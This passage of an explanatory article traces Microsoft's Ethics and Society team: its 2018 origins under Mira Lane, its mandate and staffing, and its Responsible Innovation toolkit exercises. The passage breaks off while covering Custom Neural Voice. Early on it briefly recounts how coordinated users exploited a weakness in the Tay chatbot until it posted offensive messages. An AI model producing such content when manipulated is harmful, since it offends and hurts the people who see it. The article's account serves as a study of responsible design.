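# Microsoft's Ethics and Society team: origins, mandate and growth

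## How did Microsoft's Ethics and Society team begin?

Ethics and Society was a team inside Microsoft's artificial intelligence (AI) engineering organisation. It helped product teams apply the company's ethical principles for AI during design. The team took its lasting form around April 2018 and had about 30 people at its peak in 2020. Microsoft closed it in March 2023, as the technology newsletter Platformer reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team had no connection with the research unit of the same name at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which Legassick and Harding announced in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* in October 2017.

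### Microsoft's AI ethics work before the team

In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to entertain 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States. Another of its chatbots, XiaoIce, had already drawn some 40 million users in China. Tay's developers had added filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the system, mainly to make it pleasant to talk to. Within 24 hours a group of users coordinated an attack on a weakness the developers had missed, and Tay began to post offensive messages. Microsoft then took it offline. In its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft admitted "a critical oversight" and wrote that the challenges of AI design are "just as much social as they are technical".

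People now begin the story of ethics at Microsoft with Tay. *4 Lessons on Designing Responsible, Ethical Tech* (Green and Lim, 2020), which summarises a study of the company by the World Economic Forum and Santa Clara University, connects the chatbot's failure to the principles that Microsoft adopted two years later. That connection may well be right for the company as a whole, but it is harder to extend to Ethics and Society, because the team's founder, Mira Lane, described how it began in two interviews and did not mention Tay in either.

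Two other things happened between Tay and the principles. On 29 September 2016 Microsoft (2016) announced a new AI and Research Group under Harry Shum, a computer vision specialist, which joined the company's research laboratories to its AI product work and had more than 5,000 people. Lane's team would start there. The company also set up Aether, an internal committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts that advises Microsoft's leaders on AI ethics. (The name is short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research".)

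The sources give different start dates for Aether. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website, Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who chairs the committee, founded it with the company's president, Brad Smith, in 2016, but the same page gives 2017 as its first year. Microsoft gives 2017 as the launch date. That July, Horvitz (2017) wrote in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences* that the company had "recently announced" the committee. Most likely, the founders agreed on the committee in 2016 and it started work the year after, though nobody involved has said so. Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) is similarly inconsistent about when the company's responsible AI work began, placing it "nearly seven years ago" (2016) in one paragraph and in 2017 a few paragraphs later.

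Microsoft published its principles in January 2018, in a book called *The Future Computed*. Axios' *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI* (2018) fixes the release to the evening of the 17th. Announcing the book, Smith and Shum, in *The Future Computed*, listed six principles:

- fairness
- reliability and safety
- privacy and security
- inclusivity (later "inclusiveness")
- transparency
- accountability

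According to Microsoft, Aether had helped write the six principles. Smith and Shum named all six in one sentence of their announcement and did not explain how any of them should change the work of an engineer building, say, a speech recogniser.

The Office of Responsible AI, which now writes Microsoft's responsible AI rules and coordinates their governance, dates from 2019. It grew out of Aether and took over its review of "sensitive uses", which are AI applications that could seriously injure someone, affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, or restrict human rights. In the spring of 2018, Microsoft had principles and a committee to advise its leaders, but no central office to turn the principles into requirements.

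### Lane's condition

Lane came to AI ethics from design. She had studied mathematics and computer science at the University of Waterloo and worked as a developer, programme manager and designer. She was also a practising artist. Her fullest account of the team's founding is a podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Human-Centered Design with Mira Lane*, part of a series that Microsoft sponsored.

As Lane told it there, she took a three-month sabbatical and spent it making art, much of it video. She also thought about her career, and felt "really unsettled about where technology was going", how people talked about it and what it was doing to society. She wanted to get closer to AI. Back at Microsoft, she asked around for a role, and the AI and Research group was looking for a design manager. Lane agreed to take the job on one condition: "I'm demanding that we have an ethics component to this work."

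Lane gave a slightly different account in an earlier interview with Halmi for *Role Models in AI*, a series for the education non-profit AI4ALL. She recalled writing an internal paper about technology and artists and sending it to a few vice-presidents. One of them was starting a new business group within AI and Research and proposed that she run its design team. This version doesn't mention the sabbatical, and the vice-president approaches Lane, whereas in the podcast she asks around. The two accounts can easily be reconciled, since circulating a paper is one way of asking around. In both, Lane accepted the design job only on the understanding that it would include ethics.

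No independent account of that negotiation exists. Lane had an obvious interest in how the story sounded, but she told it in much the same way to two interviewers. Her job title at the time of the first interview, Director of Design and Ethics, also fits the bargain she described. If she is right, Ethics and Society began as one of the terms on which she accepted a different job, rather than as a company decision to create an ethics team.

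Lane pressed the point then because the group's job was to turn AI research into products, and research "was getting so close to engineering," she said in the TWIML AI interview, that new techniques could reach the market fairly quickly. She saw an opportunity to make "responsible innovation" a formal practice, by which she meant anticipating and reducing a technology's harms while people are still designing it. The speed supports her argument because it gives other people less time to notice problems before a product is released, so the people building the product may be the only ones with a chance to look for them.

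Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the group similarly in *Satya Nadella email to employees* (Nadella, 2018), writing that the primary goal in setting up AI and Research had been to move AI advances from research into products faster. He had just come from an internal research fair and was pleased at how quickly this was happening. Lane saw the same trend and concluded that it called for a new kind of work.

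She also doubted that the people building products were ready for that work. Lane told the podcast that computer scientists graduate without having taken an ethics class. Designers at least think about users, but in her view they think about the ideal user and seldom about how someone might exploit the product. In *Responsible innovation*, an essay on Microsoft's design site, she wrote that design schools do not teach ethics either and that people often fail to see ethics as a design problem. This helps explain why Lane put the ethics group next to a design group, when a legal or policy department might have seemed more natural.

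Design and ethics were originally one unit. Lane told Halmi that her group handled all the design and ethics work in an organisation called AI for Business. Its duties included producing visual materials, considering the ethical implications of new technology and experimenting with creative uses of AI.

### Dating the team

Lane gave no year for these events and Halmi's interview is undated, but several details point to the winter of 2017–18. The series came out on Wednesdays "this winter". Lane mentioned that Microsoft already had a company-wide ethics board, presumably Aether, which the company announced in 2017. Her title still placed her in AI for Business, which Nadella broke up at the end of March 2018. Lane said she had written her paper on artists about a year before, so the job offer probably came in late 2016 or in 2017.

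That fits what is known of the business group. According to *The Futurist Technologist*, Singh's profile of the Microsoft executive Gurdeep Singh Pall, Pall became corporate vice-president for Business AI in early 2017. He still held the post that October, when he gave the talk described in Microsoft's *Transforming your business with AI* (2017). Pall is therefore the obvious candidate for the vice-president who hired Lane, but this is a guess because she did not name the person.

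The April 2018 date comes from Arathi Sethumadhavan, the team's head of user research. In a 2020 podcast interview, PolicyViz's *Episode #185*, she said that the group had started "in its current state during April of 2018 or so" and that her manager had previously led "a similar sort of a team" called Biz AI and Ethics. She did not name the manager, but the description closely matches Lane's job in AI for Business. The team therefore has two possible start dates. Lane's ethics work probably goes back to 2017, under another name and mixed with design, while the team that lasted until 2023 started in spring 2018.

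Sethumadhavan did not explain what changed in April. The best available explanation is Nadella's email to all employees on 29 March 2018. The important change for Lane's team was that Nadella dissolved Business AI. He sent its customer service, marketing and sales teams to the company's business applications group. He moved another of Pall's teams, Ambient Intelligence, to AI Perception & Mixed Reality, a new group under Alex Kipman that brought together Microsoft's work on speech, vision and mixed reality (technology that blends digital objects with a person's physical surroundings). Kipman's group was part of a new engineering division, Cloud + AI Platform, under Scott Guthrie.

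The team, called Biz AI and Ethics, thus lost its parent and the first half of its name within days of the date that Sethumadhavan remembered. Nadella never mentioned the team. His one paragraph on ethics is mostly about Aether, which he credited to Shum and Smith, though Horvitz's page names Horvitz and Smith instead. The inference that the reorganisation produced the team's new form is therefore based on timing, but what is known of the following months supports it.

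The first supporting evidence is a job title in The Human Show's *Jacquelyn Krones* (2018), a podcast episode released on 6 August 2018. Krones was "Principal for Ethics in the AI Perceptions and MR Group", where MR means mixed reality, so Kipman's new group had at least one ethics post within about four months of its creation. On the podcast, which covers social science in industry, Krones discussed how to apply high-level principles in daily product work.

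The second is Lane's own description of where she worked. In the TWIML AI interview, she placed herself in an engineering group that "touches all the speech, language, and vision technologies", which is close to Nadella's outline of Kipman's group and nothing like a business applications unit. TWIML AI published the episode on 22 February 2019, but the recording almost certainly dates from between the spring and the end of 2018. Lane mentioned a meeting-room device that Microsoft had shown "earlier this year" at Build, its spring developer conference, and the 2019 conference had not yet taken place. Nadella's email of late March 2018 refers to that year's conference as upcoming, so Lane was describing the new arrangement when it was less than nine months old.

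It is unclear whether the team took the name "Ethics and Society" in April 2018 or in the months after. Krones's title in August 2018 mentioned only "Ethics", but when the podcast appeared in February 2019, Lane was Partner Director for Ethics and Society.

### From AI and Research to Cognition

The move changed what the team had to work on. Business AI had made applications for particular tasks, such as customer service. Kipman's group made Microsoft's own products, but it also built speech and vision services that other companies use as components through Microsoft's Azure cloud. A fault in one of these components can affect every product that uses it, and Lane said in the podcast that her colleagues did not always know how a customer meant to use the technology.

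After 2018, people gave different names for the team's parent organisation, partly because they were referring to different levels of it. Sethumadhavan told PolicyViz in 2020 that she worked in Microsoft's cloud and AI business. Iasa Global's *Steve Sweetman*, an undated biography of a colleague who ran the team's customer and strategy planning, also uses "Cloud + AI". Both labels correspond to Guthrie's division, one level above Kipman's group, so the team had not necessarily moved again.

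By the end, the team belonged to a group called Cognition, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Green and Lim described the Cognition team as working on products that use augmented and virtual reality, computer vision and AI. Nadella gave Kipman a very similar brief in 2018, so Cognition looks like the same group under a later name, although neither Microsoft nor anyone on the team has said so explicitly. If it is, Ethics and Society moved to a new parent group only once, in the spring of 2018, and spent the next five years among the engineers who built Microsoft's speech and vision technology.

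## What was the team asked to do, who worked there and how large did it become?

Ethics and Society's job was to show product teams how Microsoft's AI principles applied to their work and "to create rules in areas where there were none", a former employee told Platformer. The employee said people would look at the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies."

This employee spoke in 2023, after Microsoft had closed the team, and had a reason to stress what the company was losing. But Sethumadhavan described the job similarly in 2020, when the team was at full strength. She told PolicyViz that ethics meant, among other things, "translating principles to everyday work", respecting the needs of people who would never pay Microsoft for anything, and dealing with a product's harms before release.

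Neither Sethumadhavan nor Lane wanted the work to look like compliance. Sethumadhavan called ethics a potential competitive advantage, and Lane told TWIML AI that a speech recogniser that works for men but not for women is a worse product that customers would not want. This was a sensible pitch for a team that needed engineers to cooperate, but it is less persuasive when the safer design takes longer to build or sells less.

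### Working with product teams

Sethumadhavan said an engagement started with a "formal handshake" with the product team's leaders. Lane said her group then worked alongside the engineers, did its own research and turned the findings into several alternative designs, which the product team could combine as it liked. She wanted her group's recommendations to be "principled, intentional, and evidence-driven", and she asked product teams that disagreed to respond with their own evidence. She admitted that some of them "maybe don't enjoy being with us sometimes".

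As Lane described it, the team mostly gave advice. It was more careful with what she called "consequential scenarios", such as automated decisions and other high-stakes uses, but she had not found a procedure that suited every case.

Sethumadhavan wanted product teams to hear from affected people at every stage, from the first idea until after release. But Sharon Lo, a product manager on the team, said in Brown Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics Team* (2020) that her group would come to people who had already spent months on a product and ask them to brainstorm "all the bad things your technology can do to harm people". By then, a product team has usually made many of the choices an ethics team would want to discuss.

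Lane said she heard few objections about profit and that people usually asked how to do the work at scale. Josie Young, a programme manager who moved from London to Seattle in 2020 to join the team, also found Microsoft receptive. She told Byford in *The business of AI ethics with Josie Young* (2021) that in her previous job, as a consultant, she had sometimes had to get user research into a project by presenting it as something the data scientists needed. At Microsoft she had the backing of published principles and senior management. But both women were speaking publicly as current employees, and Microsoft sponsored the series in which Lane appeared, so they were unlikely to describe serious resistance in these interviews.

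Lane's best example of making rules was her group's work on data, where engineers can act on specific rules much more easily than on the word "transparency". Researchers, some of them at Microsoft, had proposed "datasheets", which record how someone collected a dataset, what it contains and how others may use it. Lane compared them to nutrition labels. The published specifications were long, so her group chose the core fields to build into its engineering platform first and planned to add others later. It was also reviewing how Microsoft collected data for its speech, language and vision technologies. A group that wanted to reuse another's data could then check what the data contained and whether it had the right to use it.

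### Lane's framework for responsible innovation

Lane told the podcast that her group's framework had "five big components", but her description clearly separates only about four:

- anticipating where a technology might go, including what happens when someone builds it into a larger system or uses it at scale
- reflecting on one's own biases, assumptions and motives for building it
- bringing in diverse voices, especially people who would object to the project
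- creating with intention, so that the result fits the company's principles and values and people can trust it

She may have counted organisational culture as the fifth, since she turned to it next. Another guess, based on Sethumadhavan's interview, is that a company has to respond to new knowledge as regulations and public feeling change. Sethumadhavan added this after covering culture, diverse perspectives and principled development, and Lane's list has nothing equivalent.

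Only the last of the four parts refers to Microsoft's principles, so the framework was broader than the mandate the former employee described. A product might satisfy all six principles even if its makers had no good answer to Lane's question, "Why are we doing this?" Sethumadhavan similarly advised other companies to ask first whether technology can solve the problem at all.

### Why Lane wanted two levels

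The podcast's host, Sam Charrington, asked Lane where in a customer's organisation this kind of work should sit. She said "everywhere", admitted that this was a terrible answer, and then gave a more useful one based on Microsoft.

Aether, the company's advisory committee, worked at the corporate level, where a company can settle its values and guidelines. Lane thought that such a body "can't live alone", because its guidance could "just be PR speak" without people to apply it. A team inside engineering can try the principles on real products and report back on where they worked and where they didn't. It can also bring the committee problems that nobody there had considered, which might lead to a broader principle. Without a corporate partner, however, different engineering groups would each solve their own problems, and their solutions taken together might not be consistent with the company's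 principles.

The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but Lane was also arguing for her own team. She called the arrangement an "experiment" and gave no example of a principle that her group's feedback had changed. She also did not discuss what happens when the ethics team disagrees with the engineering executives who control its staff and budget. A team inside engineering has very little distance from those executives, less than a corporate committee has.

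### The team's place in Microsoft's governance

By early 2021 the two levels had grown into a system with more parts. Microsoft's *Putting principles into practice*, a guide for other organisations, Green and Lim's summary of the World Economic Forum case study, and Young's interview all describe it.

| Body | What it did | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aether | Advised senior leaders and gave guidance to teams, through six working groups on subjects such as fairness, safety and sensitive uses | Microsoft |
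| Office of Responsible AI | Set company-wide rules, prepared staff and customers to follow responsible practices, reviewed sensitive uses and worked on public policy | Microsoft |
| RAISE (Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering) | Helped engineers to implement responsible AI tools and systems | Green and Lim |
| Responsible AI Champs | Advised colleagues in engineering and field teams and passed difficult cases upwards, in addition to their full-time jobs | Microsoft |
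| Ethics and Society | Worked directly with product teams to apply the principles to what they were building | Byford and Young |

These roles overlapped. The Champs, whom their leaders nominated, also helped product teams follow the principles, but they did so part-time, while Ethics and Society had full-time specialists. Both the Office of Responsible AI and Ethics and Society wrote rules. No published document explains how they divided this work, but most likely the office wrote the rules that applied to everyone, and Lane's team wrote guidance for particular technologies, such as synthetic voices, where the general rules were too broad to help.

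Microsoft's published descriptions of its governance barely mention the team. In the World Economic Forum case study *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), Green and Lim describe a hub made up of Aether, the Office of Responsible AI and RAISE, with the Champs as spokes. They leave out Ethics and Society but praise Judgment Call and Community Jury, two exercises that Lane's team had published. The team certainly existed at the time, since Young recorded her interview on 19 February 2021, six days before the case study came out.

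Microsoft's own guide mentions only that "some engineering groups have assembled teams" to help them follow company-wide rules, and it doesn't name any. *Our approach to responsible AI*, a short Microsoft statement from 2020, names Aether and the Office of Responsible AI as the bodies that put the company's principles into practice. It lists "Data Sheets" among the tools that Aether's working groups had put into use, but doesn't mention the work Lane had described on the podcast.

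The simplest explanation is that Ethics and Society belonged to one part of engineering and had no formal place in the company-wide structure. Others in that part of engineering also worked on responsible AI. *You're Not Solving the Problem You Think You're Solving*, an episode on Channel 9, Microsoft's video site for developers, featured the team's head of design and Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI for Cognitive Services, the company's ready-made speech, vision and language services. If this explanation is right, the team's authority depended on the executives who ran its part of engineering and on the product leaders who agreed to work with it.

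### Who worked there

Three accounts of the staff all mention designers and engineers but differ on the other roles. In her essay for Microsoft's design site, Lane also named user researchers, psychologists and ethicists, "and more". Sethumadhavan also named user researchers and project managers, and Platformer also mentioned philosophers.

All three lists include engineers and designers. The philosophers in Platformer's list are probably the ethicists in Lane's. Some of the psychologists in Lane's list may have been user researchers, since Sethumadhavan has a doctorate in human factors psychology, the study of how people interact with complex systems. She had worked on aviation and then on medical devices, where bad design can kill people.

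The managers had quite different backgrounds. Lo had a computer science degree and had spent several years in a more conventional job at Microsoft before she "talked her way" into the team, according to Brown Alumni Magazine. Young had worked on the ethical use of AI in the British public sector and had designed a process for building feminist chatbots. She told Byford that she was proud never to have written a line of code. She thought product teams made up only of technical people had blind spots, and that someone had to translate social science into terms those teams could use.

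Sethumadhavan said she expected engineers and data scientists to think about a technology's benefits and harms, but not to interview the people it affected, because that takes different skills. Her user researchers did the interviews and surveys. Lane had already described the research side of the group as "fairly large" in the podcast released in February 2019.

None of the three lists includes lawyers or policy specialists. Sethumadhavan said that the team brought in experts on technology policy, law and human rights for some projects because its own expertise "may be limited". MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* reports that Microsoft created a full-time post in AI policy and ethics in 2018 and gave it to Tim O'Brien, but nothing connects that post with Lane's team. Lane's "and more" could include a policy specialist or two, but policy was probably not one of the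 team's main disciplines, since the team sought outside help with it.

### Who led it

Lane led the team as partner director, Sethumadhavan ran user research and Josh Lovejoy ran design. AWE's *Josh Lovejoy*, a speaker page for a 2019 augmented reality conference, gives his title as principal design manager. Smart Design's *Ethical interactions*, an undated event page from a design consultancy, lists Rick Barraza as the team's "principal design lead". He may have succeeded Lovejoy or worked alongside him.

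Steve Sweetman, the team's head of customer and strategy planning, was also director of the Office of Responsible AI at some point, according to Microsoft's *Steve Sweetman articles*. It isn't clear which job he held first, but his career suggests that people could move between that office, which wrote the company's rules, and the team that worked with engineers.

In 2023 GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that Lane had joined Google as a senior director after 18 years at Microsoft. The item doesn't give the date of her last day or name a successor, and no known source does. Platformer's account of the team's final months does not mention her. GeekWire dates the start of her work on the team to 2017, and Young gives the same year with a "maybe". That date fits the earlier design and ethics unit.

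### How large it became

Sethumadhavan said the team had "about 30 or so" people. Her figure dates from the second half of 2020, since Play Podcasts, a podcast directory, dates her episode to 17 November 2020, and she said in it that the group was a little over two years old. Platformer later reported that the team was at its largest in 2020, with roughly 30 employees. The number is fairly reliable because it comes from both a manager speaking at the time and a news outlet relying on current and former employees more than two years later.

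No headcount from 2018 or 2019 is known, so it is unclear how fast the team grew. Lane already ran a design and ethics group, so she almost certainly did not start alone in April 2018, but nobody has said how many of that group's members came with her. Even if she had started alone, the team would have reached 30 by the autumn of 2020 with a net gain of about one person a month.

Thirty people was a substantial team for this kind of work. Microsoft counted 129 full-time responsible AI staff in the whole company in 2023, after several more years of growth. Still, Ethics and Society had only about one member for every 4,800 employees, in a workforce that Green and Lim put at more than 145,000. Lane wanted "every engineer" to ask who would use a technology and what could go wrong, and she worried that otherwise only "small pockets of us" would discuss it. A team of 30 could work closely with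 only a few product teams at a time, so it needed methods that the others could use without its help.

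## How did the team turn principles into exercises for product teams?

Ethics and Society published three of its methods as a Responsible Innovation toolkit. Judgment Call is a card game in which players write product reviews in the voice of people the product affects. Harms Modeling is an exercise for listing and rating the ways a product could hurt people. Community Jury is a moderated session in which people affected by a product question the team behind it and discuss the product's design.

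Lane announced the toolkit in her undated essay for Microsoft's design site. The essay came out in November 2019 at the earliest, because one of its photographs has a credit from that month. The toolkit was public by June 2021, because Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) searched for AI ethics toolkits that May and June and included Harms Modeling and Community Jury in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, their critical study of 27 of them. The game is older, and a version of it probably existed by the end of 2018, because Lane described it in the TWIML AI interview.

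In that interview, Lane said her group wanted to make it acceptable to discuss what could go wrong. For example, people who demonstrated a technology at all-hands meetings also had to show "the dark side of it". The exercises let smaller groups have the same conversation.

### Judgment Call

*Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019), presented at a design conference in June 2019, describes the game as a combination of value sensitive design and design fiction. Design fiction means writing about an imagined object or event as if it were real, for example, in a customer's review of an unreleased product.

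Value sensitive design is an older research tradition. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003) define it as an approach that "accounts for human values in a principled and comprehensive manner" throughout design. It combines conceptual work (whose values are at stake, and which ones), empirical work (what those people think and do) and technical work (how a product's features support or undermine the values). One of their case studies applies it to web browser cookies and informed consent. Judgment Call mostly covers the conceptual part, since players work out who might care about a product and why, without studying those people.

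UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, an entry in an online collection of ethics methods, gives the steps in brief. IoF2020's *Review Break Game Rules*, an adaptation for a European smart farming project, explains them more fully. A game goes roughly like this:

1. The players choose a product, ideally their own, or a fictional scenario.
2. They list its stakeholders. Direct stakeholders interact with the product, indirect stakeholders feel its effects without using it, and excluded stakeholders cannot use it, perhaps because of a disability.
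3. Each player draws a stakeholder card, a rating card and a card with one of Microsoft's six AI principles. (The original deck also has a wild card.)
4. Each player writes a review from that stakeholder's point of view, with that rating and that principle in mind.
5. The players share the reviews and discuss what they have learned.

In the TWIML AI interview, Lane gave the example of a woman in a car with a voice recognition system. If the woman gave it one star, Lane said, she would probably write, "I had to yell a lot and it didn't recognize me." Lane didn't name a principle for this review, but fairness and inclusiveness both fit. Her group would then track the problem and look for a fix.

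Writing a review turns a vague worry about fairness into a specific complaint, in a form product teams already know. The cards also make criticism easier, because a player who draws one star has to find fault with the product, and nobody has to volunteer to criticize a colleague's work. Lane gave a similar reason for using a game, writing that many people naturally avoid conflict and that games can create "safe spaces" for hard conversations.

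In the farming version, three to eight players take 60 to 90 minutes and write two or three reviews each. They shuffle the reviews before reading them aloud. A hacker counts as a direct stakeholder and may give a product five stars because it is easy to break into, so a high rating can be a sign of a problem. At the end, the group can hand the reviews to whoever is responsible for developing the product. Some problems can be addressed without a redesign. For example, a farm that buys robots might train its workers or change their procedures.

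The obvious objection to the game is that players invent the stakeholders. An engineer who has never had trouble with voice recognition can write a convincing review as someone it doesn't work for and still get her complaint wrong. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) argue in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* that such failures of imagination are a central difficulty in anticipating risks, because harms depend on context and may be impossible to observe. Lane replied that the game "is not intended to replace performing robust user research". That is a fair answer, but a busy product team may be tempted to stop after the game, which takes about an hour, because research takes much longer.

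### Harms Modeling

Harms Modeling is more systematic. According to Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*, a product team first defines the technology's purpose, use cases and stakeholders. The list of possible stakeholders covers the project's sponsors and builders, direct and indirect stakeholders, and marginalised groups, and it can extend to future generations and even to places such as historic buildings. The product team then asks what customers and non-customers value, how they should benefit and how the technology could harm them.

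The product team then looks for harms in four categories, which Microsoft calls the "core pillars" of responsible innovation:

- injuries, which may be physical or psychological
- denial of consequential services, such as a job, a home or a loan
- infringement of human rights, including privacy
- erosion of democratic and social structures, for instance through the spread of false information

Microsoft suggests four sentence templates for turning these categories into specific risks. The table lists them, slightly shortened, with illustrative car examples based on Lane's voice recognition system. Microsoft did not identify the harms in these examples.

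| Situation | Template | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | If someone uses [feature] for [use case], [stakeholder] could experience [harm]. | If a driver uses voice control to send messages, passengers could lose privacy because the microphone also records them. |
| Unintended use | If [user] tries to use [feature] for [use case], [stakeholder] could experience [harm]. | If an insurer tries to use the recordings to judge drivers' tempers, a driver with a loud voice could lose her cover. |
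| System error | If [feature] fails during [use case], [stakeholder] could experience [harm]. | If voice control fails to recognise a woman asking for directions, she could crash while repeating herself. |
| Misuse | [Malicious actor] could use [feature] to cause [harm] to [stakeholder]. | An abusive partner could use the log of voice commands to follow and frighten a driver. |

Only the system error matches Lane's one-star review. The other three harms would remain even if the system understood everyone perfectly, and that accuracy would make it more useful to the insurer and the abusive partner. None of the four examples belongs under the erosion of democratic structures, a category that is harder to apply to a car than to a social network.

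The product team then rates each harm. Lane's essay lists severity, impact, frequency and likelihood as the factors, but the sample assessment pictured beside it uses severity, scale, probability, frequency and "potential". Likelihood is the same as probability, and "impact" may mean scale, the number of people affected. The mismatch hardly matters in a discussion, but it would matter to anyone comparing two product teams' ratings.

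Lane called Harms Modeling the "ethical equivalent" of threat modeling, in which security engineers try to predict how someone might attack a system. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (2022) extends threat modeling to cover the harm that a system, or a malicious user of it, could do to other people. Lane had already told TWIML AI that engineers were used to asking how someone could attack a system, but not how someone could use it to harm a community.

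The comparison was a good way to present the exercise to engineers, who already accepted threat modeling as a normal part of building software. But the comparison is weaker when a product team has to rate the harms. A security engineer can often test a suspected weakness by attacking it, but a product team can't easily test before release whether passengers will feel watched or whether insurers will ask for the recordings. In the car, a recognition failure might be frequent and usually minor, while stalking would be rare and severe. Lane called the work "more of an art than science", and Microsoft describes the model as "a qualitative approach", so the product team has to judge for itself which harm matters more.

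These judgments can vary widely between raters. In *Farsight*, a study by Google researchers (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), seven people with responsible AI experience rated the likelihood and severity of 989 harms, with three raters for each harm. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They worked from short descriptions in a spreadsheet, and a product team that discussed its ratings would probably agree more often. Still, with so little agreement among experienced people, the ratings are better suited to starting a discussion than to deciding whether a product is safe to release.

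### Community Jury

A team can run both Judgment Call and Harms Modeling without outsiders. Lane acknowledged this problem in her essay, writing that however often people exercise their moral imagination, "it's still our imagination", and their own experience shapes it. Community Jury was her group's way of bringing in other people's experience. It adapts the citizen jury, in which members of the public learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations.

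The jurors are people the technology will affect, directly or indirectly. Lane wanted them to represent the diversity of the community, including differences in age, gender identity, race, introversion, attitudes to privacy, and speech, vision or mobility. Engineers, designers and project managers attend for the product team, along with any other experts who can answer detailed questions. A neutral moderator guides the brainstorming and deliberation. Lane recommended sessions of "at least 1.5 to 3 hours" to give jurors time to absorb new information and work out solutions with the product team.

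Community jurors hear from the product's experts before they deliberate, and they help to design solutions, whereas a focus group mostly collects people's reactions. OECD's *Responsible innovation toolkit*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, also lists consensus as a benefit, since the jurors can look for common ground. As an example of someone whose knowledge might help, Lane described a school bus driver who is responsible for 30 children, which a brilliant car safety engineer has probably never experienced.

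Three hours is a short time for a jury like Lane's. In FARI's *A citizen jury for socially acceptable AI systems*, a researcher on a Brussels project describes asking jurors to give up three full Saturdays. Few product teams could run anything that long, so Lane's version is more practical, but its jurors have much less time to understand the technology or question what they hear. They also learn about the product from the people building it. Lane doesn't mention any requirement that the product team accept the jury's conclusions.

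Wong and colleagues counted Community Jury among the few toolkits in their study that went beyond technical work, but found that neither it nor Harms Modeling explained how to identify particular stakeholders or how to engage them afterwards. This is slightly harsh on Community Jury, because Lane did list the ways jurors should differ from one another, though a product team would still have to find such people and persuade them to come. Wong and colleagues also wondered what Microsoft meant by a "neutral" researcher. Madaio, one of the three, worked at Microsoft Research, so some of this criticism came from inside the company.

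This gap also affects Lane's defence of Judgment Call. A Microsoft product team that needed real user research could turn to her group's researchers, but a small company that found the toolkit online would have to do that research, the hardest part, on its own.

### The designers' workshop

Lane's group also created an intensive two-day workshop to teach designers about deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Lane told TWIML AI that the group did this because there was a large gap between what Microsoft's engineers were discussing and what its designers knew.

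The workshop explained neural networks through things designers already knew, such as Photoshop. In one exercise, participants left their seats and acted out a simple neural network. They also wrote code in Python and tried techniques such as style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. Lane wanted designers to experience these ideas as well as learn the words, so that they could have a meaningful discussion with an engineer. The designers also needed to understand that AI systems are probabilistic. Unlike the software most of them had designed for, an AI system may give an answer that is only likely to be right.

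Demand was so high that the group ran the workshop every quarter, and engineers and product managers came too. Lane gave no figures and did not say whether the workshop changed participants' designs.

### Did the exercises change products?

Green and Lim concluded from their study of Microsoft that tools such as Judgment Call and Community Jury were "key to helping to change behaviours". They also saw the effects of Microsoft's responsible AI work in several products, including Custom Neural Voice, its service for creating synthetic voices. But they credited those effects to a programme of principles, technical tools and workshops, and their summary gives no measurements, so it is impossible to tell how much the exercises contributed, if at all.

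The Google study comes closest to a controlled test. Wang and colleagues were evaluating Farsight, their tool for spotting harms in applications built on large language models (the kind of AI behind modern chatbots). They compared two versions of Farsight with a written guide that combined Harms Modeling with a separate list of harm types. Each of the 42 participants first listed possible harms of an email summariser without help, then used one of the three aids on a different application, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser without help.

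The 14 people who used the guide named an average of 0.14 fewer harms at the end than at the start, practically no change. Users of the two Farsight versions named 2.42 and 3.00 more. This is a poor result for the guide, but only a limited test of Harms Modeling. The researchers were comparing it with their own tool, participants had at most 25 minutes, and they worked individually, whereas Microsoft recommends doing the exercise as a group. The comparison also measured what people had learned from the guide, and a product team could get a useful list of harms from Harms Modeling without getting better at listing them unaided.

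As with Microsoft's exercises, the evidence for many other responsible AI tools is limited. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. Most of the evaluations tested whether people could use a tool, usually in small studies outside real product work, and few tested whether it changed how anyone developed AI.

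### What Microsoft still publishes

Lane promised in her essay that her group would regularly add practices to the toolkit. In October 2024, about a year and a half after Microsoft closed the team, the toolkit's page still listed only the original three practices and one other entry. That entry was guidance Microsoft developed with the Green Software Foundation on making cloud computing more efficient and reducing its effect on the climate.

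By July 2025 Microsoft had rewritten the page under the heading "responsible engineering" and removed Judgment Call and Community Jury. Harms Modeling stayed, with the same four categories and comparison to threat modeling, but Microsoft now called it an "informal framework". The page Microsoft published in May 2026 was almost identical.

Microsoft has not explained the change, and product teams may still use the other two exercises internally. Harms Modeling is the easiest of the three to keep in engineering guidance because one person can do it alone. Judgment Call needs a group of players, and Community Jury needs people from outside the company.

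## What did the team change in Microsoft's products, and why was it closed?

Sethumadhavan told PolicyViz that once a product's leaders had agreed to work with Ethics and Society, the team stayed with the product from start to finish. It began with an exercise such as Harms Modeling. Later it might bring engineers together with affected people, as in a Community Jury, because she found those people's own words "extremely powerful". She also thought that most people have good intentions and so are easy to persuade with data.

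Lane told TWIML AI that much of the team's work was confidential. Only a few cases are public, and they turned out very differently.

### Custom Neural Voice

Sethumadhavan said that in 2020 Custom Neural Voice needed 500 to 1,000 utterances from a person to build a synthetic voice, which could then say things the person had never said. She compared this to a voice deepfake. Earlier in the interview, she had mentioned a fraud in which someone used a fake voice to deceive the chief executive of a British company.

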